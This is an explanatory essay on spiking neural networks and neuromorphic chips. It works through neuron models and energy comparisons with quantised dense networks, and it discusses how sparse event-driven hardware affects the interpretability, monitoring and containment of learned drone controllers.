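# Spiking neural networks and neuromorphic chips: energy efficiency and the safety of learned controllers

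## Spiking neurons, neuromorphic chips and learned controllers

A spiking neural network is an artificial neural network whose neurons keep an internal state over time and communicate by sending spikes when that state crosses a threshold. A spike is a brief event that usually carries one bit. A dense network, the ordinary kind used in image classifiers and chatbots, computes every activation as a number on every pass, even if the input has not changed. Neuromorphic chips are processors designed for spiking computation. They keep memory beside the computing circuits and work mainly when events arrive.

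Spiking neurons and neuromorphic chips are loosely modeled on the brain, which runs on about 12 to 20 watts by an estimate in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues, 2021). Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems at Manchester, says too much about the brain remains unknown for engineers to use it as a blueprint (quoted in Scallan, 2026, *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*). They instead borrow a few principles, such as putting processors to sleep when no spikes come in and storing data close to where the chip uses it.

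Neuromorphic chips seem well suited to drones, robots and implants, which run on small batteries. In a drone or a robot, a network's mistakes can also make a heavy machine move in the wrong way. This raises the questions of whether spiking networks on neuromorphic chips save as much energy as their proponents claim, and whether sparse, event-driven computation makes a machine's controller easier or harder to understand, monitor and stop.

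### One neuron, worked by hand

Most engineering work uses a simple model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It goes back to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg with currents of different strength and duration, observed how long the leg took to twitch, and concluded that a neuron behaves roughly like a circuit of one resistor and one capacitor. Charge builds up and leaks away. In discrete time steps, Eshraghian and colleagues write the model as

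$$U[t] = \beta\,U[t-1] + W X[t] - \theta\,S[t-1]$$

where $S[t] = 1$ (a spike) if $U[t] > \theta$, and $S[t] = 0$ otherwise. $U$ is the membrane potential, the neuron's running internal state. The leak factor $\beta$ is the share of the potential that survives from one step to the next, $WX[t]$ is the input multiplied by its weight, and $\theta$ is the threshold. The last term is the reset: one step after a spike, the neuron loses an amount of potential equal to the threshold.

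As an example, a neuron has a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.9, a constant weighted input of 0.4 per step, and a potential that starts at zero.

| Step | Carried over | Input | Reset | Membrane potential | Spike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | no |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.760 | no |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.084 | yes |
| 4 | 0.976 | 0.4 | −1 | 0.376 | no |
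| 5 | 0.338 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.738 | no |
| 6 | 0.664 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.064 | yes |

With this input, the neuron keeps firing every third step. An input of 0.1 or less would never make it fire, because the leak would cancel the input before the potential passed the threshold.

Some implementations set the potential to zero after a spike, and others multiply the subtracted threshold by $\beta$. Eshraghian and colleagues say that, in their experience, this multiplication can improve accuracy, though nobody has worked out why. With either change, the neuron in this example still spikes at steps 3 and 6. Some low-power commercial chips, including BrainChip's Akida, omit the leak. This saves a multiplication, but an event from ten seconds ago then counts as much as one from a second ago.

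With an input of 0.45 instead of 0.4, the neuron still fires at steps 3 and 6, but its potential at step 6 is 1.30 rather than 1.06. The spikes are identical in the two cases until step 8, when only the neuron with the larger input fires. A log of spikes therefore omits some information about the network's state.

Because of this state, the same input can also produce different outputs depending on what came before it. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) show in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* that a spiking network is formally a kind of recurrent network (one whose state depends on its own previous state), even when none of its connections loop back.

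### What a spike can carry

A single spike is only one bit, so a neuron encodes information in how many spikes it sends or when it sends them. In a rate code, a bright pixel produces many spikes and a dark pixel few. The time window, $T$, is the number of steps the network spends on one input, and it limits the code's precision. Over four steps, a neuron can send zero to four spikes, which gives five distinct levels. Finer gradations need more steps or more neurons. In a latency code, a bright pixel produces an early spike and a dark pixel produces a late one or none, so one spike per neuron can be enough.

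Eshraghian and colleagues describe a trade-off between rate codes, which tolerate a missed spike and provide more signal to learn from, and latency codes, which need fewer spikes and so fewer memory accesses. An overseer who counts spikes per neuron can capture a rate code but can miss a latency code completely, since every neuron may fire exactly once whatever the input.

Another scheme, delta modulation, sends a spike only when the input changes by more than some amount. Event cameras do this in hardware. Each pixel sends data only when the brightness it detects changes, so a static scene produces almost no data.

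Newer chips also let spikes carry more than one bit. Loihi 2, a research chip from Intel, supports graded spikes, which carry an integer of up to 32 bits (Orchard, Frady and colleagues, *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2*, 2021). *The Intel Neuromorphic DNS Challenge* (2023), by Intel researchers, acknowledges that graded spikes have no biological motivation. Intel added them because digital hardware can support them with little more overhead than binary spikes, and because they improve precision and speed. A network that sends graded spikes is still event-driven, since a silent neuron sends nothing, but its messages closely resemble the activations of a dense network.

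### Three ways to obtain a spiking network

Dense networks learn by gradient descent. The training software calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Spikes break this procedure. If the input in the worked example goes from 0.40 to 0.41, every membrane potential changes a little, but the spikes still fall at steps 3 and 6, so the calculated effect on the output is exactly zero. In mathematical terms, as Neftci and colleagues explain, the derivative of a spike with respect to the potential is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is not well defined.

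Direct training with surrogate gradients gets around this with a deliberate inconsistency. When the network runs forward, its neurons use the real threshold. When the software works backwards to assign blame for the error, it substitutes the slope of a smooth curve for the slope of the threshold. One popular choice is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\left(\pi\,(U-\theta)\right)^2}$$

which is largest at the threshold and falls away on both sides. At step 2 of the example, where the potential is 0.76, it gives a slope of about 0.20 instead of zero, and learning can proceed. The resulting gradient is biased, and Eshraghian and colleagues say frankly that they have no idea why this particular curve works so well. The method also needs a lot of memory during training, since the software must store the state of every neuron at every time step.

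Conversion avoids the problem by training a dense network first and then translating it into a spiking one. For example, an activation of one third becomes a neuron that fires on every third time step. Training can use all the tools of ordinary deep learning, and when Eshraghian and colleagues wrote, conversion gave the best results on difficult still-image datasets. But the translation is approximate, and making it accurate usually requires a long time window, which loses some of the energy savings.

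The remaining route is a local learning rule, which changes each weight using only signals present at that connection. The best known, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the sending neuron fires shortly after. The rule doesn't require an error signal to travel back through the network, so a chip can apply it while operating, which is called on-chip learning. Local rules have been hard to use successfully in deep networks, and most of the strong results come from the other two routes.

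The training method matters a good deal for safety. Surrogate gradients and conversion normally produce a network whose weights stay fixed once it is on the chip, but a local learning rule can keep changing them after deployment, so the network in use may differ from the one that was tested.

### Inside a digital neuromorphic chip

Loihi 2 has 128 neuromorphic cores and supports about a million neurons and 120 million synapses (connections), according to *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026). Each core has its own memory for the states of its neurons and the weights of their incoming connections. The main difference from a conventional processor is that there is no large shared memory from which the cores must fetch weights.

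A time step goes roughly as follows. Spikes arrive at a core as messages. For each spike, the core looks up the weights of the connections it reaches and adds them to running totals that the target neurons will use in the next step. Reading one weight and adding it to one target's total is a synaptic event, the basic unit of work on these chips. Meanwhile, the core updates its neurons using the totals from the previous step and sends messages to other cores for each neuron that fires. On Loihi 2, these messages travel over a grid of links, first horizontally and then vertically (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026, *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*). Each core also has hardware counters for synaptic events, memory reads and neuron updates, which users can read after a run. Message traffic is harder to observe, so Timcheck and colleagues had to write a separate tool that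 infers it from the network's configuration.

The cores then synchronise at a barrier between steps. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) explains that on the first Loihi, neighbouring cores exchange messages to signal that they have completed the step, and that a step takes as long as its computation and communication require. These chips are often called asynchronous, and their circuits are, in that the cores share no common clock. But a network running in this mode still advances one step at a time and has a definite state at each barrier.

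TrueNorth, a digital chip that IBM demonstrated in 2014, has 4,096 cores of 256 neurons each and advances on a global signal, typically 1,000 times a second. Its synapses cannot learn, as *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) notes, so a network does not change once it is loaded onto the chip.

SpiNNaker2, from Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small general-purpose processor cores that simulate neurons in software. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) describes how a timer wakes the cores at each step, for example every millisecond. Each core then processes the spikes it received during the previous step and updates its neurons. Fast cores don't have to wait for slow ones, so cores can get out of phase if the load is too high, and Scholze and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee exactly reproducible results. An investigator who replays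 a drone's sensor log on an overloaded chip might not get the same flight commands twice, although a lighter load or a longer time step should prevent this.

### Analog and memristive devices

The first neuromorphic engineers worked with analog circuits, in which the membrane potential is a physical voltage that rises and leaks away without having to be computed. Orchard and colleagues note that the field has since shifted towards digital designs, but some researchers still work on analog ones. Some analog designs use memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. A memristor's conductance, the inverse of its resistance, can serve as a synaptic weight. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, so the same component stores the weight and multiplies by it. Schegolev, Bastrakova and colleagues (2024),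 in *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks*, review these devices along with superconducting and optical ones, and find that no approach has a decisive advantage so far.

The weights on a digital chip are numbers, so an overseer with access to the chip's memory can copy them, store them and load them onto another chip. Analog components vary from one device to the next, drift with temperature and age, and pick up noise, so the same settings on a second device give a similar but not identical network. The worry that neuromorphic systems can't be copied or restored exactly is therefore reasonable for memristive hardware, but for digital chips like Loihi 2 or TrueNorth it needs some further reason, such as learning on the chip.

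### Two meanings of "neuromorphic"

In AI safety, "neuromorphic" also has a quite different meaning. On the forum LessWrong, "neuromorphic AI" means AI that copies most of its functionality from the human brain, and whose creators may understand that functionality only well enough to simulate it. Some safety writers consider this especially unsafe because a partial copy of the brain could lack the advantages of both a whole brain emulation and an AI designed from scratch. A whole brain emulation, which would reproduce a human brain in full, might also reproduce human values, while an AI designed from scratch might have a design clean enough for theoretical guarantees.

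That argument is about where a system's design came from and how well its makers understand it, not which chip it runs on. An AI that copied the brain's learning methods could run on ordinary graphics processors, and spiking chips can run networks that aren't brain-like. In *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (2016), IBM's researchers mapped standard image-recognition networks onto TrueNorth. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) adapts a language model to that chip. Every SpiNNaker2 core even has a dedicated circuit for matrix multiplication, the main operation in dense networks.

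*Neuromorphic control for optic-flow-based landings of MAVs using the Loihi processor* (Dupeyroux, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2020) describes landing a drone with a spiking network of only 35 neurons. A network this small may be unsafe, but not because it copied human values imperfectly.

### A drone and three safety tasks

The landing network is a learned controller, which is a trained network that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues (2023) described a larger one they built in *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*. It is a useful example because its parts are easy to tell apart.

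An event camera on a one-kilogram quadrotor points down at the floor. About 200 times a second, the first Loihi chip takes in the latest events from the four corners of the image and runs a copy of the same spiking network, with about 7,200 neurons, on each corner. Each copy estimates optical flow, which is how fast and in which direction the floor appears to move. A single linear layer combines the four estimates with the drone's roll and pitch and the motion the operator requested, and produces commands for thrust and attitude. A conventional autopilot carries out those commands.

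The researchers trained the vision part with surrogate gradients on 25 minutes of recorded flight. They found the linear layer with an evolutionary search in a simulator, which repeatedly tested many candidates, kept the best and mutated them. They then ran the result on the real drone without further training.

Suppose this drone starts to drift sideways over a striped carpet. Interpretability means finding out from the network's internals why it behaves as it does, here perhaps by identifying which neurons respond to the stripes as if they were motion. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues made a small start on this by plotting each layer's spikes. Activity in the first encoding layer and the final pooling layer rose and fell with the input, whereas two middle layers stayed active through their own recurrent connections, largely independently of the camera input. These plots are informative but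 far from enough to explain a particular command.

Monitoring means watching a running system for signs that it is failing or misbehaving. The drone's vision system assumes a flat, static floor, so a monitor might compare the spike rate (the average share of neurons that fire in a time step) with its range in normal flight and raise an alarm when the drone crosses a staircase. The monitor doesn't have to explain the problem, but it has to be quick, because at 200 commands a second, the controller can issue many bad ones before a person reacts.

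Containment means being able to limit, freeze, restore or stop a system, whatever it has learned. For the drone, this could mean an autopilot that blocks extreme tilt, weights that can't be changed in flight, a saved copy of a version known to work, and a backup controller that can take over. Cutting the power also stops the network, but the one-kilogram drone would then fall and could hit someone below.

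### The argument to test

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that event-driven hardware undermines the usual ways of overseeing AI, and that the features which make it efficient are also the ones that cause the difficulty. Explaining what a network attended to, they say, would require correlating the spikes of millions of neurons at microsecond resolution. They describe such systems as "harder to freeze, replicate, or inspect" than the AI for which current rules were written. In general form, the argument has four steps:

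1. Spiking controllers on neuromorphic chips use far less energy than dense networks doing the same job.
2. They do so because their events are sparse.
3. The same sparsity changes what an overseer can see, check or stop.
4. The safety analysis of learned controllers must therefore change when they move to this hardware.

Step 3 is compatible with both optimistic and pessimistic views. An optimist can accept it and hold that a network is easier to read and monitor when few neurons fire at a time than when all are active at once. Kashif and colleagues take the pessimistic view, arguing from general properties of the hardware. Much of their case also rests on weights that keep changing after deployment, which is separate from sparsity. TrueNorth is event-driven but cannot learn, and the Delft group's drone flew with weights that were fixed after training.

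The argument is also weaker than it looks if step 2 fails. Local memory and low-precision numbers also save energy, and a dense network can use both. If they account for most of the saving, an engineer could get most of the efficiency without sparse spikes, and could still use whatever oversight methods already work for dense networks.

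## When spikes save energy and when they do not

A spiking network is more energy-efficient than another network if it performs equally well and uses less energy on the same task, such as classifying one image or issuing one flight command. Most of the disagreement about spiking networks comes from which network they are compared with. Researchers tend to find large savings over an unoptimised dense network, but small savings or none if they optimise the dense network first. The first two steps of the safety argument are that the savings are large and that they come from sparse events, so both depend on which comparison is fair.

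### The choice of rival

For *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025), Lunghi, Silvestrini and colleagues trained 82 networks, some spiking and some dense, to classify land use in satellite photographs. To compare energy use independently of hardware, they counted operations. An addition counted as two thirds of a multiplication-plus-addition, because it involves two numbers rather than three. By this measure, the spiking convolutional networks needed 50 to 80% less energy than their dense counterparts, but those with latency codes were also about 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the dense networks.

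The dense networks in this count perform every multiplication, including multiplications by zero. But the usual activation function (ReLU) turns every negative number into zero, so many activations in a dense network are zero, and suitable hardware can skip those multiplications. If 80% of activations are zero and the hardware skips them all, the dense network's count falls by 80%, which equals the largest saving that Lunghi and colleagues report. They also ignore quantisation (using numbers with fewer bits) on the grounds that engineers can quantise both kinds of network. This works for the weights of both, but a spike is already a one-bit number, so quantising the activations helps only the dense network.

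Two other groups calculated the energy used by VGG16, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *All in one timestep* (Castagnetti, Pegatoquet and Miramond, 2025) compares the spiking version with a dense network that uses full-precision numbers. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares the spiking version with a dense network whose activations have only three or four bits. The table gives the spiking network's energy as a multiple of the dense network's.

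| Time window | Full-precision rival (Castagnetti and colleagues) | Low-precision rival (Yan and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 steps | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| 8 steps | 1.10 | 1.97 |

With four time steps, the spiking network uses 35% less energy than one baseline but saves no energy compared with the other. The two groups also used different energy models, so the choice of baseline doesn't explain the whole difference. Both models count the energy used for memory as well as arithmetic.

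### Additions, multiplications and memory

The usual argument for spiking networks is that they save energy by avoiding multiplication. In a dense network, each connection multiplies an activation by a weight and adds the product to a running total, which is called a multiply-accumulate. A spike is either present or absent, so the chip just adds the weight when a spike arrives. Addition uses less energy because multiplying in binary amounts to several additions. For example, to multiply a weight by a three-bit number, a circuit adds up to three shifted copies of the weight.

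Davidson and Furber (2021), in *Comparison of Artificial and Spiking Neural Networks on Digital Hardware*, give energy figures for a 22-nanometre manufacturing process. A multiply-accumulate uses about 0.29 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), and they put an addition at a fifth of that, 0.06 pJ. But reading a 32-bit number from a small on-chip memory uses 0.30 pJ, about as much as the multiply-accumulate.

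In the scheme that Castagnetti and colleagues model, each time a spike reaches a connection, the chip reads the weight and the target neuron's membrane potential, then writes the new potential back. They estimate that for VGG16 with four time steps, additions use about 0.2% of the spiking network's energy, while reading and writing membrane potentials uses about 70%. Arithmetic uses about 10% of the full-precision dense network's energy, so even additions that used no energy could save only about a tenth of that network's total. The rest of the spiking network's 35% saving has to come from moving less data, which in a spiking network means sending fewer spikes.

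Davidson and Furber estimate that handling one incoming activation takes as much energy as 12 additions and handling one spike takes as much as 7, so a spiking network uses less energy only if it needs fewer than 12/7, or about 1.7, spikes to convey an activation. Their estimate leaves out the weight read and counts a memory write as one addition, although they also say that a write uses about as much energy as a read, which is five additions. Correcting both raises the figures to 21 and 16 additions and lowers the limit to about 1.3 spikes. Davidson and Furber point out that a code with so few spikes is hardly a rate code any more.

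### The quantised twin

Yan and colleagues make the choice of rival less arbitrary by constructing one for each spiking network. This rival, which they call a twin, is a dense network with the same structure and the same weights, whose activations have just enough bits to represent every spike count that the spiking neurons can produce. There are $T+1$ possible counts over $T$ steps, so the quantised twin needs

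$$b = \lceil \log_2 (T+1) \rceil$$

bits per activation, where the brackets mean rounding up. For four steps, that is three bits.

By their theorem, the twin can match a spiking neuron's output exactly under three assumptions. The neuron does not leak. After a spike, it subtracts the threshold from its potential rather than resetting to zero. Its net input at every step is at least zero and less than the threshold.

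Under these assumptions, the potential left after each step always lies between zero and the threshold. Each spike uses up one threshold's worth of input, and the rest stays in the potential, so the number of spikes is the total input divided by the threshold, rounded down. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.6 per step reaches 0.6, then 1.2 (a spike, leaving 0.2), then 0.8, then 1.4 (another spike, leaving 0.4). After four steps, it has received 2.4 and sent two spikes. The twin gets the same answer in one pass by adding up the inputs and rounding down.

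The theorem's assumptions exclude the leaky neuron that most engineering work uses and any code in which the timing of spikes carries information. Real networks also have negative weights, which can make a neuron's net input negative. Suppose the inputs over four steps are 0.9, 0.9, −0.9 and −0.9. The neuron fires at the second step, and later inputs can't cancel that spike, so it sends one spike although its total input is zero. The twin would give zero. Yan and colleagues discuss inputs that are too large, but their proof doesn't deal with this case. Three bits are still enough to hold the count, but the two networks are no longer guaranteed to compute the same function, which would matter to anyone who hoped to interpret a spiking network by studying its twin.

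A near match between the spiking network and its twin is enough for an energy comparison, and Yan and colleagues check for one by experiment. With VGG16, the two networks' accuracies differ by less than half a percentage point at every time window they tried. The largest gap in their image tests is 1.7 points, for ResNet-18 on a harder dataset.

### Counting the energy

The spike rate, $s_r$, measures how active the spiking network is, and the activation density, $d$, is the share of its twin's activations that aren't zero. Each non-zero activation corresponds to between 1 and $T$ spikes over $T$ time steps, so the spike rate must lie between $d/T$ and $d$. With four steps and a density of 20%, it can be anything from 5% to 20%.

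Over the whole time window, the spiking network performs $T s_r$ additions per connection on average. The twin performs $d$ multiply-accumulates. If a multiply-accumulate costs $k$ times as much as an addition, the spiking network uses less energy on arithmetic when

$$T s_r < k\,d.$$

The full model adds the energy of reading and writing each neuron's membrane potential once per step. This makes little difference for a neuron with thousands of inputs, because the added energy is divided among all of them.

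Data movement includes carrying the signal from one core to another and reading the weight at its destination. In sparse transport, only active neurons send signals, but each message needs an address and has to pass through routers, so each useful bit takes a lot of energy. In dense transport, every neuron sends its value in a fixed order. This needs no addresses and takes little energy per bit, but neurons also send zeros, and the receiving core reads a weight for each of them.

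Yan and colleagues put a sparse bit at 3 pJ for each hop between neighbouring cores, based on published figures for Intel's first Loihi chip. They put a dense bit at 0.25 pJ, from their own measurement of a 22-nanometre on-chip network. If $w$ is the energy of one weight read, the costs per connection over one hop are

$$\text{spiking, sparse: } T s_r\,(3 + w)$$
$$\text{twin, sparse: } d\,(3b + w)$$
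$$\text{twin, dense: } 0.25\,b + w$$

The spiking network can also use dense transport, at a cost of $T(0.25 + w)$. Each network gets whichever option is cheaper for it.

### One case worked through

Yan and colleagues regard four time steps and a spike rate of 0.1 as typical of published spiking networks. At those values, the spiking network performs 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 additions per connection. If 20% of the twin's activations are non-zero, the twin performs 0.2 multiply-accumulates per connection. The spiking network therefore uses less energy on arithmetic if $0.4 < 0.2k$, so a multiply-accumulate must use more than twice the energy of an addition ($k > 2$).

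On data movement, the spiking network costs $0.4 \times (3 + w) = 1.2 + 0.4w$. The twin's activations have three bits, so sparse transport costs it $0.2 \times (9 + w) = 1.8 + 0.2w$ and dense transport costs it $0.75 + w$. The spiking network has to beat both:

- It beats dense transport if $1.2 + 0.4w < 0.75 + w$, so if $w$ is more than 0.75 pJ.
- It beats sparse transport if $1.2 + 0.4w < 1.8 + 0.2w$, so if $w$ is less than 3 pJ.

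| Weight read (pJ) | Spiking network | Twin, sparse | Twin, dense | Lower energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.05 | twin |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 1.50 | equal |
| 1.30 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 2.05 | spiking network |
| 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 3.75 | equal |
| 5.00 | 3.20 | 2.80 | 5.75 | twin |

When weight reads are cheap, the twin can afford to send everything and read every weight. When they are expensive, the number of reads is what counts, and the twin needs only half as many as the spiking network, which reads a weight again for every repeated spike. Only in between does the spiking network win, and its advantage there is never more than about 16%. (Dense transport doesn't help the spiking network here. It is cheaper than sparse transport only when a weight read costs less than about 0.06 pJ, and the twin wins there anyway.)

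Weight reads from a chip's local memory seem to fall below this range. Davidson and Furber put a 32-bit read at 0.30 pJ. Yan and colleagues report that a spiking network should switch from sparse to dense transport at a spike rate of 12 to 17%, depending on weight precision. With their transport costs, this implies reads of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 pJ. The typical spiking network therefore uses more energy at one hop than a comparable non-spiking network.

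Shorter distances help the spiking network. If many connections stay within one core, so that signals travel half as far on average, both limits halve. Yan and colleagues find that with this time window and spike rate, the two networks break even at about 0.46 hops when neither reuses a weight after fetching it. If the spiking network can fetch each weight once and keep it for all four steps, break-even rises to 0.67 hops. If both networks process large batches and reuse their weights heavily, it drops to about 0.05 hops, because weight reads then hardly matter and the twin's low-energy dense transport determines the result.

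The comparison also depends on which kinds of transport the chip supports. If an engineer already has a chip with only an event network, the twin has to use sparse transport instead of dense. The spiking network would then use less energy whenever a weight read takes less than 3 pJ.

On the other hand, the model may overestimate the energy the twin needs for sparse transport. It assumes that a three-bit event takes three times as much energy as a one-bit event, although both need only one address. With sparse transport, the twin would send half as many events as the spiking network in this example. If every event took the same energy, the twin would therefore use exactly half as much energy on data movement, however much energy a weight read takes. Equal energy per event is an extreme assumption, but Intel's researchers say that graded spikes add little overhead on Loihi 2.

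Castagnetti and colleagues report a similar result for spikes that can take several values. Their network fired about 130,000 ordinary spikes per image over four time steps, but only 57,000 four-level spikes in a single step, at nearly the same accuracy. The estimated energy fell from 0.65 to 0.34 times that of the full-precision network. Sparse events save energy here, as step 2 of the safety argument requires, but they don't have to be one-bit spikes.

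### Results for image and language networks

The break-even spike rate is the rate below which a spiking network uses less energy than its quantised twin. Yan and colleagues calculate it for neurons with 4,096 inputs, one hop, and a twin in which 80% of activations are zero. With four-bit weights and five time steps, it is about 5.7%. (*The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a critique of spiking networks, quotes an older figure of 6.4% from the same group.)

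A rough calculation supports this result. Moving the twin's three-bit activations takes 0.75 pJ per connection with dense transport. At a spike rate of 5.7%, the spiking network sends 5 × 0.057 = 0.285 spikes per connection, and moving them takes 0.86 pJ. The spiking network makes up the difference mainly by reading weights less often, because it reads a weight only when a spike arrives.

Spikes must be sparser to save energy over longer time windows. With eight-bit weights, the break-even spike rate is 29.7% for one time step but only 8.2% for three. At a fixed rate, the number of spikes grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, whereas the twin's activations grow only with the logarithm of $T$.

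To see where actual networks fall, Yan and colleagues trained pairs of spiking and quantised networks, recorded their activity, and put these numbers into the model. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, they assumed an average of 0.64 hops and heavy reuse of weights.

| Time steps | Accuracy of spiking network | Spike rate | Energy relative to twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.987 |
| 4 | 90.7% | 6.4% | 1.026 |
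| 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.406 |
| 6 | 92.9% | 7.7% | 1.824 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.243 |
| 8 | 92.9% | 8.5% | 1.966 |

The spiking network uses less energy than its twin only at three steps, where it saves 1.3% and both networks are about 11 points less accurate than at seven steps. Reaching 93% accuracy requires a spiking network that uses about twice as much energy as its twin. That ratio falls again at eight steps because the nine possible spike counts (zero to eight) no longer fit in three bits, so the twin needs four.

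This was also the best result in these image tests. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the spiking VGG16 used 1.26 times its twin's energy even at three steps. The spiking ResNet-18 used 1.07 and 1.02 times its twin's energy on the two datasets. A larger network on ImageNet, a dataset of full-size photographs, needed ten steps and used 2.23 times as much energy as its twin.

A dense network can also avoid multiplication, without sending repeated spikes. Yan and colleagues also modelled a dense twin that processes its activations one bit at a time, shifting and adding the weight for each bit that is 1. Non-zero activations contained only 1.1 to 1.3 such bits on average. Compared with this twin, the spiking VGG16 used about the same energy at three steps on CIFAR-10 (a ratio of 0.998), slightly more at four, and clearly more in the other ten cases.

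Transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, do worse. In tests on seven language tasks, about a third of the spiking neurons fired in each step, far above the rate at which sparse transport stops paying off. Both networks then do best with dense transport. The weights are reused so often that reading them costs almost nothing, and what remains is $T$ one-bit messages per neuron against a single message of $b$ bits. The energy ratio is therefore close to

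$$\frac{T}{\lceil \log_2(T+1) \rceil}$$

which is 1.5 for three steps, 2.33 for seven and 3.75 for fifteen. The full model gives 1.500, 2.338 and 3.762 on one of the tasks. For a spiking version of Llama-2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, it gives 3.793 at fifteen steps. A spiking network that runs this way is also no longer event-driven in any useful sense, since every neuron sends a bit at every step whether it fires or not. Whatever sparse events do for an overseer, good or bad, they wouldn't do it here.

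### Cheaper events and one-spike codes

These results depend heavily on the assumption that moving a sparse bit takes twelve times as much energy as moving a dense one. Yan and colleagues varied this ratio for VGG16 in twelve cases, covering six time windows on each of two datasets, while holding the energy for a dense bit fixed.

| Cost of a sparse bit relative to a dense bit | Spiking energy relative to twin | Cases the spiking network wins |
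| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.594 to 0.872 | 12 of 12 |
| 4 | 0.541 to 1.020 | 11 of 12 |
| 12 | 0.987 to 2.270 | 1 of 12 |
| 64 | 1.316 to 2.282 | 0 of 12 |

This is a strong objection to the paper's headline result, because nearly all the image results would reverse on a chip where the energy needed to move events, relative to dense data, was a third of what it was on the first Loihi. Designers of specialised accelerators are already working to reduce this overhead. Reducing it would help the language models much less, since their neurons fire so often that sending only events loses most of its advantage.

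The other way to save energy is to send fewer spikes, for instance with a one-spike latency code in which neurons with zero activation stay silent. Yan and colleagues estimated the energy of such a code for the same VGG16 networks, still assuming that a sparse bit takes twelve times as much energy as a dense one. The spiking network now used less energy than its twin in five of six cases on CIFAR-10 and two of six on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio of the spiking network's energy to its twin's was 0.661, at four steps.

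They calculated the number of spikes from activations they had already recorded, so the result is an estimate of how much energy the code would need, not a test of a network that uses it. Someone would still have to train a latency-coded network to the same accuracy in the same number of steps. The twin could also send each non-zero activation as one graded event. It would then send exactly as many events as the latency code does, and the comparison would again depend on how much energy the extra bits need.

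The code that makes spiking networks look best on energy is also the kind that an overseer can't read by counting spikes.

### How earlier estimates compare

Davidson and Furber's limit of 1.7 spikes assumes a dense network that saves no energy by reusing weights or skipping zeros. In *Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?*, Dampfhoffer, Mesquida and colleagues (2023) considered dense implementations ranging from simple to highly optimised. They concluded that a spiking network can compete up to a limit of between 0.15 and 1.38 spikes per connection per input, depending on the dense implementation it is compared with.

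Fono, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable AI*, explain why optimising the dense network makes such a difference. Its operations happen in a predictable order, so a chip can fetch a weight or a partial sum once, keep it close to the arithmetic circuits, and use it many times before fetching the next. Spikes arrive in no predictable order, which makes this reuse much harder to plan. For AlexNet, another image-recognition network, they put the break-even point at about 0.4 spikes per connection with a single time step.

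Multiplying the break-even spike rates from Yan and colleagues by the number of steps puts their thresholds on the same scale. The result is 0.285 at five steps with four-bit weights, and roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the shorter windows they report. The estimates therefore agree better than they first appear to. To use less energy than a well-optimised dense network, a spiking network has to average well under one spike per connection, and probably under half a spike.

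These studies also reach different conclusions about leaky neurons. Dampfhoffer and colleagues found that neurons without a leak use less energy. The formula in Fono and colleagues explains this, because a leak makes the chip read, multiply and rewrite every membrane potential at every step, even if no spikes arrive. But a leak also makes neurons fire less. When Yan and colleagues increased the leak in their five-step VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the spike rate fell from 7.1% to 5.7% and the energy ratio from 1.41 to 1.12. They kept the weights fixed and don't report the accuracy of the leaky versions, so part of that saving may have come with a loss of accuracy.

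*Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats a spiking network with $T$ steps as comparable to a dense network with $T$-bit activations, whereas Yan and colleagues use the logarithm. Shen, Zhao and colleagues match the amount of work, while Yan and colleagues match precision. Four time steps and a four-bit number take similar amounts of work because both involve four one-bit operations, but four steps of equally weighted spikes can express only five values, while four bits can express sixteen. The dense network is therefore more precise for similar work, or does less work for the same precision.

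Shen and colleagues define a connection's "bit budget" as the number of time steps times the bits per weight times the bits per spike. On a reprogrammable chip, they found that the energy per operation grew roughly in line with this budget. For still images, extra time steps are a poor way to add precision. On CIFAR-10, with one-bit weights and a bit budget of four, one time step of four-bit spikes reached 95.0% accuracy, while four time steps of one-bit spikes reached 93.9%.

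The result was the opposite with event-camera recordings of moving images. Sixteen steps of one-bit spikes reached 79.8%, while a single step of sixteen-bit spikes reached only 35.8%. The order of events in these recordings carries information, which the network loses when all the events arrive in one step. This matters for robots and drones, whose sensors produce constantly changing data.

### What the model leaves out

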